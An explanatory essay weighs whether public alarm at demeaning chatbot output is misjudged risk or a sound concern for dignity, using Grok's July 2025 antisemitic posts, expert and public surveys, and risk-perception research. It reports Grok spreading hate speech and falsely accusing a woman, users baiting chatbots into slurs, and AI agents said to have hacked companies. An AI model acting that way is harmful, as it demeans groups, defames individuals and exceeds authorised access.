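# Offensive and demeaning chatbot outputs: harm to dignity or misjudged risk?

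## Slurs, stereotypes and insults from chatbots, and why their importance is disputed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok sometimes insult people, repeat stereotypes about them, or treat them with less respect than others receive. Members of the public often object strongly to such output. Some specialists in AI risk think these objectors are mistaken about which AI behaviors are dangerous. Others think the objection reflects a sound judgment about dignity, roughly the equal standing that every person has. Researchers have surveyed both the public and specialists on how they rank these outputs among other AI harms. One well-documented case, from July 2025, involves Grok.

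### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly on his social network X when users tag it. On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that the company had improved it significantly. By the following Tuesday it was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In one widely viewed thread, it purported to identify a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, and pointed to the Jewish surname on an X account it had tagged. When users asked why the surname mattered, it replied with a string of stereotypes about Jews. Another user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the "problem", and it named Hitler. The tagged account appears to have been unconnected to the woman, and what looks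 like the same video had been on TikTok since at least 2021.

The Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reports Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been too eager to please users who were manipulating it. xAI gave a fuller explanation at the end of the week, with an apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical part of the statement, which says that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some code and accidentally added a set of old instructions to those given to the language model behind Grok. Engineers then experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them for the offending replies. One told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct",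 another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and stay engaging. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok repeat the hatred already in a thread when it should have refused. The company switched the replies off after about 16 hours, deleted the instructions, and simulated the original threads to check that the fault had gone.

Journalists had meanwhile pointed to a different instruction. Over the holiday weekend, xAI had added a direction to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims to Grok's published instructions, as *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also reported. Both explanations may be true, since both concern instructions. But xAI's explanation, a rule about matching the tone of a thread, accounts well for the replies to neo-Nazi accounts that were egging the chatbot on and less well for the Nazi references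 that, as Engadget noted, appeared without prompting.

Governments reacted within a day, though to different posts. On July 9 a criminal court in Ankara issued an order against posts that insulted President Erdogan, the founder of the Turkish republic and religious values. The order covered some 50 posts and Grok stayed accessible in Turkey, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), though the Associated Press called the order a ban. The Global Voices article places the order in a long record of censorship, noting that a Turkish court fined a journalist that same month for insulting the president. Also on July 9, Poland's digital minister wrote to the European Commission to request an investigation of the antisemitic posts under the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic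 posts*. This EU law requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

The Commission called in xAI the following week, Kolodny reported in *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. In September, the Commission sent X written questions that covered the posts, according to IT-Online. It opened a formal investigation of Grok only in January 2026, and its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), focuses instead on sexually explicit images made from photographs of real people. The outcome was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

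French prosecutors went further than the Commission. In November 2025 they added Holocaust-denying posts by Grok to an existing inquiry into X, the Associated Press reported. By May 2026 they had opened a criminal investigation that includes complicity in denying crimes against humanity, according to *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026). In the United States, the Department of Defense awarded xAI a $200 million contract within days of the episode, alongside contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Kolodny noted.

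### What counts as demeaning output

Demeaning output presents a person or group as inferior or as deserving less respect. Slurs and insults are its most obvious forms. For example, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes profane and racist posts about Islam and Hinduism that Grok produced in March 2026.

Stereotyping output attributes fixed traits or roles to people because of the group they belong to, and it need not contain a rude word. A chatbot asked for stories about a hospital may repeatedly make the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. The sociologist Mike Zajko calls this pattern well known and, in *Autocompleting inequality* (2025), studied how developers train their models to avoid such output.

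Unequal courtesy is harder to notice. A chatbot might answer one user patiently and another curtly because the second writes in a dialect. Neither reply is an insult, so the unfairness shows only when someone compares the two. The closest documented finding that Zajko cites, from 2024, is that language models were more likely to produce negative judgments about speakers of African-American English, including their character, their supposed criminality and the jobs the models associated with them. This finding concerns judgments rather than courtesy, but it shows that dialect alone can change how a model treats someone.

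Offence, the unpleasant feeling people may have on seeing or hearing something, is different from all of this. The Turkish order protected a president and a national founder from insult. Many people no doubt felt offended on their behalf, but whether the posts lowered anyone's standing is a separate question.

It also matters whether users asked for the offensive content. The remark about the surname in July 2025 came without any request for antisemitism, but before the posts of March 2026, users had told Grok to be "vulgar" about a religion or a football club and not to hold back. Grok blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, in which 97 of them died, although inquests had found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed. According to MyJoyOnline, a reply from Grok's account attributed the posts entirely to the users' explicit requests. The British government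 still called the posts "sickening and irresponsible", and said that chatbots which let users share content must prevent illegal hatred and abuse.

A user's request for offensive output probably excuses it more in private than in public. A novelist who asks for a villain's ugly dialogue is the only person who reads the chatbot's answer. On X, the person who requests an insult is usually not its target, and the families of the Hillsborough dead had not requested any. Many cases fall between requested and unrequested offence. The user who asked which historical figure should deal with the "problem" did not explicitly request praise of Hitler, but the question was leading, and the chatbot was following faulty instructions from xAI to go along with the thread's mood.

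### Why language models produce it

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet, where abuse is common. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* (Aytekin, 2025) explains that if a group's name often appears near words of contempt, the model picks up the association and can reproduce it without any malice. Developers then train the model further, or fine-tune it, by paying people to judge its replies and adjusting it toward the ones they prefer. They also remove toxic material from the training data, write standing instructions, block some outputs before users see them, and hire testers to provoke failures. With these measures, leading chatbots now usually push back against derogatory language, but the old associations remain in the model. Zajko describes a cycle in which fine-tuning suppresses them, users find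 prompts that bring them back, and developers suppress them again. The Grok episode is consistent with this account. According to xAI, the underlying model had not changed, and a few lines of instruction were enough to undo the effect of its training. Live access to the internet can also lead to offensive outputs. An xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025) admits that some days after the repair, a newer version of Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as the answer.

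The problem is older than today's models. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter (now X). Within 24 hours users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologized. In 2021 a similar scandal shut down Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot. In Zajko's view, companies learned that a racist chatbot could end a product, so they trained later ones to affirm equality. This interpretation of their motives is based on documents the companies chose to publish, but it helps explain why offensive output received so much attention early on.

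### Risk, and two kinds of harm

Developers came to call all this a "safety" problem, using the same word for much larger dangers. Zajko found it applied to stereotyped gender roles, erotic content, help with building a bomb, and human extinction. When such different problems are grouped together, someone has to rank them, usually by risk.

The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its severity, or how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that demeaning output is certain to occur this year and that an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The attack is then the greater risk if it would be more than a thousand times as bad as the demeaning output. Evidence can improve the estimate of the probability, but how many times as bad the attack would be also depends on one's values.

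Catastrophic misuse and loss of control usually top such lists. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that European regulators are assessing the two companies' replies about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. Such hacking becomes loss of control in the full sense only if nobody can stop the agents.

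In February 2023, news outlets and conservative commentators circulated an exchange in which ChatGPT refused to condone saying a racial slur, even in a contrived scenario where saying it would save millions of lives. Critics took the answer as proof that developers had the wrong priorities. But hardly anyone who objects to slurs would defend that answer, and the real dispute is about cases that involve no such trade-off.

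The vocabulary for the smaller harms on the list comes from research on fairness. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a good or opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits the four with the first discussion of allocative harms in machine learning. Much early work on fairness dealt with allocative harm in hiring, lending and housing. Programs that handle language or images do not typically allocate jobs or houses, but according to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), they can change what people believe about a group, and through that the group's standing in society.

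Barocas and colleagues also divided representational harm into sub-types, according to *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024). These include stereotyping, making a group invisible, and denigration, which violates people's dignity. The example given of denigration is a Google program for sorting pictures that failed to recognize Black people as human.

Representational harms can lead to allocative ones. If an employer used a model that rates applicants lower for writing in African-American English, some of them would lose out on jobs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says that representational harms often lead to allocative ones, but that they can also be damaging in their own right. Researchers could in principle measure how bad a demeaning portrayal is by counting the jobs and loans people eventually lose because of it, but that count would leave something out if the portrayal is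 also bad in itself.

### The two positions

Some people think the public's alarm about offensive chatbot outputs is mistaken, and they point to what happened to Grok's targets. Grok's vile posts lasted 16 hours. The company switched the chatbot off, deleted posts and apologized, and the people it had insulted could go on with their lives much as before. No one could repair the harm from an engineered epidemic or an unstoppable AI system this way, so, they argue, even a small chance of either outweighs a great many insults. They say laypeople find this hard to see because everyone knows what an insult is like and screenshots of insults spread fast, whereas no one has lived through an AI catastrophe. On this view, the public's alarm is a lay misjudgment, a factual error about how likely a harm is or what follows from it, and a developer who lets it set priorities will leave people less safe.

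Those who defend the reaction reply that it need not rest on a factual error. A person can know that a chatbot's insult kills nobody and still hold that a machine that offers Hitler as the answer to Jews seriously wrongs them, whether or not any particular Jew reads the post or feels hurt by it. Aytekin argues that the offence is warranted even if the machine doesn't mean what it says, because the output repeats real histories of abuse and because identifiable people design, deploy and regulate the system. The wrong is happening now, through a product with tens of millions of users, and it falls mostly on groups that have met this kind of contempt before. Experts may know more than the public about how likely a catastrophe is, but on this view that gives them no special authority over how much it matters to be treated as an equal.

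## How the public and experts rank these outputs

Both positions assume that the public and experts rank chatbot insults differently. Testing this would require a survey that asks both groups about demeaning output and catastrophic harms in the same question. Of two large surveys published in 2026, one asked experts to rate 24 AI risks, and the other asked members of the American public about everyday chatbot failures, including racist stereotypes. Neither asked both groups about both kinds of harm, so they cannot show that the public ranks demeaning output higher than experts do.

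### The experts' ratings

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI risk.

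The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk's mean severity is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by those probabilities.

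Under business as usual, the risks with the highest mean severity (3.49) were AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design (a 21.5% chance of catastrophe), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and competition between AI developers or states (16.6%). Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) ranked fourth and fifth.

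Demeaning output was not one of the 24 risks. Most of it would fall under "exposure to toxic content" or "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". Neither made the top five, so neither had a mean severity above 3.44. But even with practical efforts to reduce the risks, the experts on average gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

Toxic content includes extremism, child sexual abuse material and advice on illegal acts, as well as hate speech and profanity, so a 5% chance of catastrophe is less absurd than it would sound for slurs alone. One expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, and that something else, such as a widespread collapse of institutions, would have to go wrong too. The average estimates may also be too high for all the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes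 much higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they used a stricter threshold of 800 million deaths.

The discrimination category has a similar problem, because it combines representational and allocative harm. One expert gave it a 70% chance of substantial harm (level 3) and a 30% chance of severe harm (level 4), for a mean of 3.3, not far below the panel's score for dangerous capabilities. That expert cited hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice. Another pointed to the treatment of Uyghurs and to decisions about immigration and military targets, and put the annual cost of unintended bias above $2 billion. A chatbot that always makes the nurse a woman belongs to the same category, but these two experts were probably not rating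 that kind of harm.

For the two categories, the study reproduces ten expert comments that the researchers chose partly because they were representative. In them, the experts wrote about deaths, money, exclusion from jobs and housing, effects on children, and who was responsible, but never mentioned dignity or insult. This suggests that many of the experts did not think of demeaning output as a harm in its own right when they rated the categories. The evidence is weak, though, because the rating form had already specified what to count.

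### Where the scale puts a slur

An expert's rating depends on what the expert expects to happen and on the level the scale assigns to that outcome. The researchers set the levels before the first round. They adapted their scale from work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and by the researcher Simon Mylius, and tested it on six experts. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here.

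| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to moderately offensive, such as minor profanity, slurs | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive content, such as hate speech, to harmful misinformation affecting thousands | Clear to systemic discrimination |
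| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment to incitement to violence, affecting thousands | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large-scale coordinated attacks to mass radicalization | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Societal breakdown to a global breakdown of truth and trust | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

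Slurs are at level 1, alongside minor injuries and losses under $10,000, though the word "minor" in "minor profanity, slurs" may be meant to apply to both. Hate speech and systemic discrimination are at level 2, alongside severe injuries without deaths. Most of Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 would count as hate speech under the content column, and therefore as minor harm. The false accusation against the woman in the screenshot might count as targeted harassment, which is at level 3.

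The claim that hate speech read by thousands of people is about as bad as a broken leg is a value judgment, and no fact about the world could prove it. It may be a good judgment, but an expert who disagreed with it had no way to record the disagreement in the ratings. If one expert thought hate speech was far worse than the loss of a million dollars and another thought it was trivial, both would still have put it at level 2 if they followed the definitions.

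One instruction to the experts could push the ratings up. When several kinds of harm were possible, they were to use the highest level that applied, according to the results dashboard from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. So if a chatbot's abuse might insult thousands of people and drive one of them to suicide, the right level was 3, because of the death. One expert did write that toxic content had already led to loss of life. Once a death or a large financial loss is possible, this rule raises the rating of the whole category, and the insult itself adds nothing to it.

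The scale also adds up financial losses across victims, but not insults. If a thousand people lose $2,000 each, their combined loss of $2 million is level 3. Hate speech seen by ten million people stays at level 2 in the content column unless it turns into harassment, incitement or something worse. An expert could rate it higher in the differential treatment column, but only by judging that it amounted to widespread discrimination.

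Even the numerical columns are inconsistent with each other. Taken literally, the top of level 3 equates 99 deaths with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per death. The top of level 4 equates a million deaths with a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The researchers acknowledge such difficulties, asking how many deaths would equal the systematic suppression of voters and conceding that a permanent authoritarian regime might rank closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think reaching a consensus on the scale itself would take a separate Delphi study.

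After the trial run, the researchers also raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. The experts who tested the draft scale had found $10 billion too low, and estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above that figure. The change left a loss of $50 billion without a level. The researchers moved the threshold because people involved in the design thought it was wrong, and they could have moved slurs up or down the scale for the same reason.

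People who put catastrophe first object that mean severity treats each step on the scale as the same size, when each step up represents a much larger increase in harm than the last. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, with at most 99 deaths, has a mean severity of 3. So does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible harm or more than a million deaths, although its expected number of deaths is over 500,000. If toxic content scored only slightly below dangerous capabilities, experts might therefore still think it much less bad. The estimated chance of catastrophe is more informative for this comparison than the mean.

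Experts also rated the welfare of AI systems, another of the 24 risks, but none of the scale's ten columns covered harm to an AI. The researchers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which several found difficult. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and warned that the low ratings did not mean the experts thought the subject unimportant. The scale covers dignity better, since the columns on rights, differential treatment and toxic content all touch on it. But no column is about being treated as an inferior, so low ratings for demeaning output would call for some of the same caution.

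One expert raised a further problem, which affects every column. The definitions did not make clear whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the extra harm compared with what would happen without it. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that overestimates kidney health in some groups of patients, which makes them less likely to get a transplant. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance would not pay for, the formula may still be better than nothing. Similarly, a stereotype in a chatbot's story could count in full, or only to the extent that the story is worse than what the user would otherwise have read.

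MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a database of things that have gone wrong with AI, also rates harm from 1 to 5 on a scale based on the Georgetown work, with added numerical criteria to "support objective assessment". These criteria help raters agree on whether a loss exceeded a million dollars, but not on whether a slur is worse than losing a thousand dollars. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the researchers asked experts which AI risks "matter most". The severity ratings cannot fully show this, because the scale had already determined much of what mattered.

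### What the experts said concerned them most

In a separate question without the scale, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned about over the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%).

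Toxic content and discrimination were again outside the top five, so at most 21.6% of people chose each one. The true shares are probably much lower. Since nobody could choose more than three risks, the 24 percentages add up to at most 300, and the top five account for about 116. The other 19 risks therefore averaged less than 10% each.

This suggests that few specialists rank offensive output first. It also shows how little they agree on what should come first. Nearly four in five left dangerous capabilities out of their top three, although many of them may have chosen another large-scale danger instead.

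The list of concerns differs from the severity ratings in places. Overreliance, which means trusting or depending on AI too much, including emotionally, ranked 8th in concern but 20th in severity. Competition between developers or states shared the highest severity score but was not among the top five concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds but outside their own field, or may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

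If the first explanation is right, vivid examples can sway experts as critics say they sway laypeople. If the second is right, experts think a harm can deserve attention even when it scores low on a standard scale, which is how defenders of the public say laypeople reason. The study can't show which explanation is right, partly because its two questions had different respondents. Everyone answered the question about concern, but only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity. So the gap does not prove that any individual expert departed from their own ratings.

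At least one expert explained why their top three included AI that works less well for some groups than for others, for example in court decisions, organ allocation and emergency medicine. They chose it because these harms have already begun and do not depend on speculative breakthroughs. People who object to chatbot insults often make the same point. It can be a claim about probability, since a harm that is already happening is certain. It can also be a view about value, that people being wronged now have a stronger claim than people who might be harmed later. Those who put catastrophe first could accept the claim about probability and still reject the view about value.

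The make-up of the panel may also matter here. Some 68% of the experts were men, and of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America and two were in Africa. Only 58 of the 272 claimed expertise in toxic content, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. The panel's mix of genders and regions could matter more for judging how bad it is to be demeaned than for estimating how likely a cyberattack is, because some people have been demeaned much more than others.

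### What surveys have asked the public

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Drawing on publicly reported incidents, they wrote 24 short scenarios in which something goes wrong with an invented chatbot named Waso. They assigned participants to scenarios at random, so about 40 people saw each scenario if every person saw only one. Eight experts also took part, but only to check which type of failure each scenario illustrated.

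Three of the scenarios involve outputs similar to those in dispute. In one, a user asks Waso for character descriptions for a creative writing assignment, and it produces ones that reflect racist stereotypes. In another, a journalist has Waso proofread an article about a female technology executive, and it changes her pronouns to male ones. In the third, a student asks for a description of a male doctor, and Waso keeps describing a woman despite repeated corrections. This last error looks like an overcorrection of the stereotype that doctors are men.

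Respondents reported which failures they were aware of, how likely they thought them, what risks they saw in them and who they thought should deal with those risks. These answers do not rank the failures by importance. Someone can think racist stereotypes are a likely failure without thinking them worse than a cyberattack. Respondents were also randomly assigned to read about different failures, a design meant to compare groups rather than to find out how any one person would order the failures.

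Participants in Li and colleagues' study named a wide variety of risks, although earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. They were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as improper data collection by a developer. Slurs and stereotypes also appear in the answers, which gives some support to critics who suspect that people notice insults because they are easy to notice. But Li and colleagues found a gap in what people know about, which is not evidence that they overrate the failures they can see.

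Other surveys that Li and colleagues summarize give the critics less support. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people considered most of a broad set of chatbot risks unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation, so these respondents did not expect frequent abuse. Lee and colleagues found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if public worry came mainly from ignorance. However, that study concerned ChatGPT's risks in general, and the correlation does not show that knowledge caused the worry.

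The surveys do suggest that the public and experts differ over who should act. In the Delphi study, experts gave the highest responsibility for almost every risk to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They gave moderate responsibility at most to users and to people who are affected by AI without using it. Many participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey wanted users and the public to help address the risks, alongside government and industry. In another survey of American adults, David and colleagues found that people generally assigned more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations.

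These questions were about AI in general. The experts disagree about offensive output in particular. One argued that developers most directly determine whether a model produces toxic content, because they choose the training data and the filters. Another thought that colleagues had overlooked how much of it comes from users who prod the AI. A third, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if the law held them more responsible than users for knife crimes.

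## Telling a mistaken risk estimate from a different value

Two people can rank the same risks differently because one of them has the facts wrong, or because they care about different things. The ranking alone does not show which. Those who defend the public's reaction to demeaning chatbots think it reflects what people care about.

1. The concern survives correction of the facts. People who object to demeaning output would still object if they knew how often it happens and what follows from it.
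2. What survives expresses a value, namely that people have equal standing and that machines should not portray them otherwise.
3. Such values deserve weight in decisions about how AI behaves.

So developers and regulators should not discount the concern as an error.

The conclusion is only that the concern deserves some weight, with no amount specified, so a person could accept it and still spend nearly every available dollar on preventing catastrophe. It also applies only to the concern that remains once someone learns the true figures. If their worry drops by half, the argument supports only the remaining half.

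### Four sources of disagreement

People may rank two risks differently because they disagree about how likely the outcomes are, how severe they would be, which outcomes to count, or reasons that don't concern outcomes. Only the disagreement about likelihood is plainly factual.

Suppose a city's housing authority runs a chatbot for its tenants and can fix only one of two faults this year. The chatbot sometimes insults tenants with foreign names, telling them that people like them always try to cheat on the rent. It also has a security hole that could let a thief take money from tenants' accounts. A tenants' representative wants the authority to stop the insults first, and the authority's engineer wants to close the hole.

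The representative has seen several screenshots and believes that one conversation in ten contains an insult. The authority's records show one in 2,000. With 40,000 conversations a year, that is 20 conversations with an insult rather than 4,000. The engineer puts the chance of a theft this year at 2%. The representative and the engineer are both estimating probabilities, and evidence could prove either of them wrong.

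Unlike the number of insults, their severity can't be checked against records. A theft would cost 5,000 tenants $200 each, or $1 million in all, so at 2% the expected loss is $20,000. If there were 4,000 insults, they would outweigh that loss as long as each was worse than losing $5. With 20 insults, each would have to be worse than losing $1,000. Correcting the number may therefore still change the ranking. A representative who thinks an insult is as bad as losing $100 should now agree with the engineer that the theft is the greater risk, while one who puts it at $5,000 should still rank the insults higher.

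This calculation counts only the tenants whom the chatbot insults. The representative may also want to count other tenants who hear about it and conclude that the authority thinks they are cheats. A survey could show how many draw that conclusion, but someone must still choose whether to count it when nobody loses money by it. Experts make such choices too. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, notes that an assessment that counts cancers but not damage to ecosystems can lead to different priorities from one that counts both. Experts who look only at the worst possible outcome may also disagree with those who average over all possible outcomes.

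Finally, the representative may say that a public authority must not insult its tenants, whatever the consequences. On this view, an insult is wrong even if the tenant reads too little English to notice it. The engineer may have the same kind of reason, such as a promise to keep tenants' money safe. Someone who reasons this way will think it irrelevant whether an insult is worse than losing $1,000.

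### Radon, nuclear waste and what people mean by risk

In real disputes, people seldom say whether they are arguing from a risk estimate or a value. Pollution is a long-running example. For the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unfinished Business* (1987), agency experts ranked 31 environmental problems. According to Bostrom, they put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In opinion polls from around the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution first and indoor air pollution much lower. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, adds that the public's five greatest health worries included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the agency's experts gave a high rating.

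The agency noted with some concern that its spending followed the public's priorities rather than its own experts'. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of a rule's benefits with its costs, later used the report to press their case. But the report also acknowledged that the experts may have ranked some problems low because the agency was already working on them. If so, the experts were rating the danger that remained after regulation, while the public may have been thinking of the danger that regulation prevented. Estimates of chatbot risk can be ambiguous in the same way. Leading models produce few slurs partly because developers train them not to, so their current rarity is a poor guide to how much that training matters.

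The psychologist Paul Slovic thought the public's view of radon reflected more than factual mistakes. His *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews studies in which people described and evaluated hazardous activities and technologies. As Bostrom summarizes such research, ordinary people can rank hazards roughly correctly by how many deaths they cause each year. But when they judge how risky something is, they also consider other qualities, such as whether it could kill many people at once and whether anyone can control it. The risk researcher Vincent Covello compiled a list of 19 such qualities from this work, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it threatens children, whether its effects are reversible, and whether risks and benefits are fairly shared. Slovic argued that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that experts ought to respect.

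On this account, a person who fears nuclear waste more than radon may know that radon kills more people. This gives limited support to those who defend the public's reaction to chatbots. Covello's list links greater concern to risks that are catastrophic, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and irreversible, which describes a loss of control over AI much better than an insult. The list also includes risks that are involuntary and fall unequally on different groups, as chatbot insults do. Overall, though, it gives no reason to expect people to worry most about slurs.

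Sunstein, a legal scholar, reads Slovic's research as evidence that the public misjudges risks. In one study, researchers told people that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated dramatic, well-publicized causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma. They also tended to think that homicide killed more people than suicide, when the opposite was true. Slovic attributed such mistakes partly to the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein concludes that sensible policymakers should generally follow science rather than the public.

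Grok's "MechaHitler" posts come to mind easily, so people who saw them may well overestimate how often chatbots produce such output. But participants in Slovic's study estimated numbers of deaths, which have a right answer. Their results are good evidence that publicity distorts estimates of frequency, but they provide no evidence that people are wrong about how bad an insult is.

Sunstein's position is also strongest where experts know the right answer. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ so widely that someone who gives a low one may be mistaken but is not contradicting an established fact.

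Sunstein contrasts this technocratic view with a populist one, in which government should respond to what citizens actually fear. A populist can deny that better risk estimates would change much. Senator Joseph Biden made that case in 1994 at the confirmation hearing of Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court nominee who had argued for giving experts more control over risk. Biden said Americans had no doubt that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors, but still feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. He treated it as common sense that people's concern would persist after their risk estimates were corrected.

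The policy scholar Howard Margolis is more skeptical. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997), he doubts that ordinary people have a richer notion of risk at all. People asked why they worry about a chemical first say that it is dangerous, meaning that it may kill people or make them ill. Yet expected harm is not among Covello's 19 qualities. Margolis suspects that people cite many of these qualities as reasons once they are already afraid. For example, people think of driving as a voluntary risk and of pesticides in food as an imposed one. But the risk of being hit by a drunk driver is also imposed, and drunk drivers kill far more people than pesticides plausibly do.

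Publicity can be an effect of fear as well as a cause. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under an overpass in New York. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the incident drew an investigation and heavy local news coverage because people already feared the cargo.

On Margolis's own theory, people go wrong by seeing only one side of a choice. Every precaution means giving something up, and skipping it leaves some danger. When people notice both, they weigh them against each other. When they notice only the danger, they think "better safe than sorry", and when they notice only what they would give up, they think "waste not, want not". People picture someone with cancer even when the chance is one in a million, but they picture nothing when a million dollars is wasted from a government budget. Experts, who have different experience, may see the waste and miss the danger.

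If Margolis is right, people may also use the word "dignity" to explain their reaction after a slur has upset them. This suspicion seems fair when someone calls a chatbot's insult dangerous but cannot say whom it endangers. It is less convincing when the person never complained of danger. People feared shipments of nuclear waste despite an excellent safety record, so Margolis had good reason to look for another explanation of their fear. Objections to a slur need less explanation because the thing people object to has actually happened.

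### When values shape beliefs

A debate in the *Harvard Law Review* made it harder to treat error and value as alternatives. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed giving more power over risk to experts whom politicians could not easily pressure. In their review, *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that he had ignored "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's picture of a good society. For example, people who value equality and distrust big business tend to think that industrial pollution is dangerous, while people who value free enterprise and established authority tend to think that it is not.

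This would explain why opinions on climate change, gun control and nuclear power go together, and why these issues divide members of the public from each other as well as from experts. The same may be true of experts. Bostrom cites research finding that university scientists saw greater risks in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants did. Kahan and colleagues therefore argued that when experts override a public fear, they detach the law from what people think society should be like, as well as correcting a factual error.

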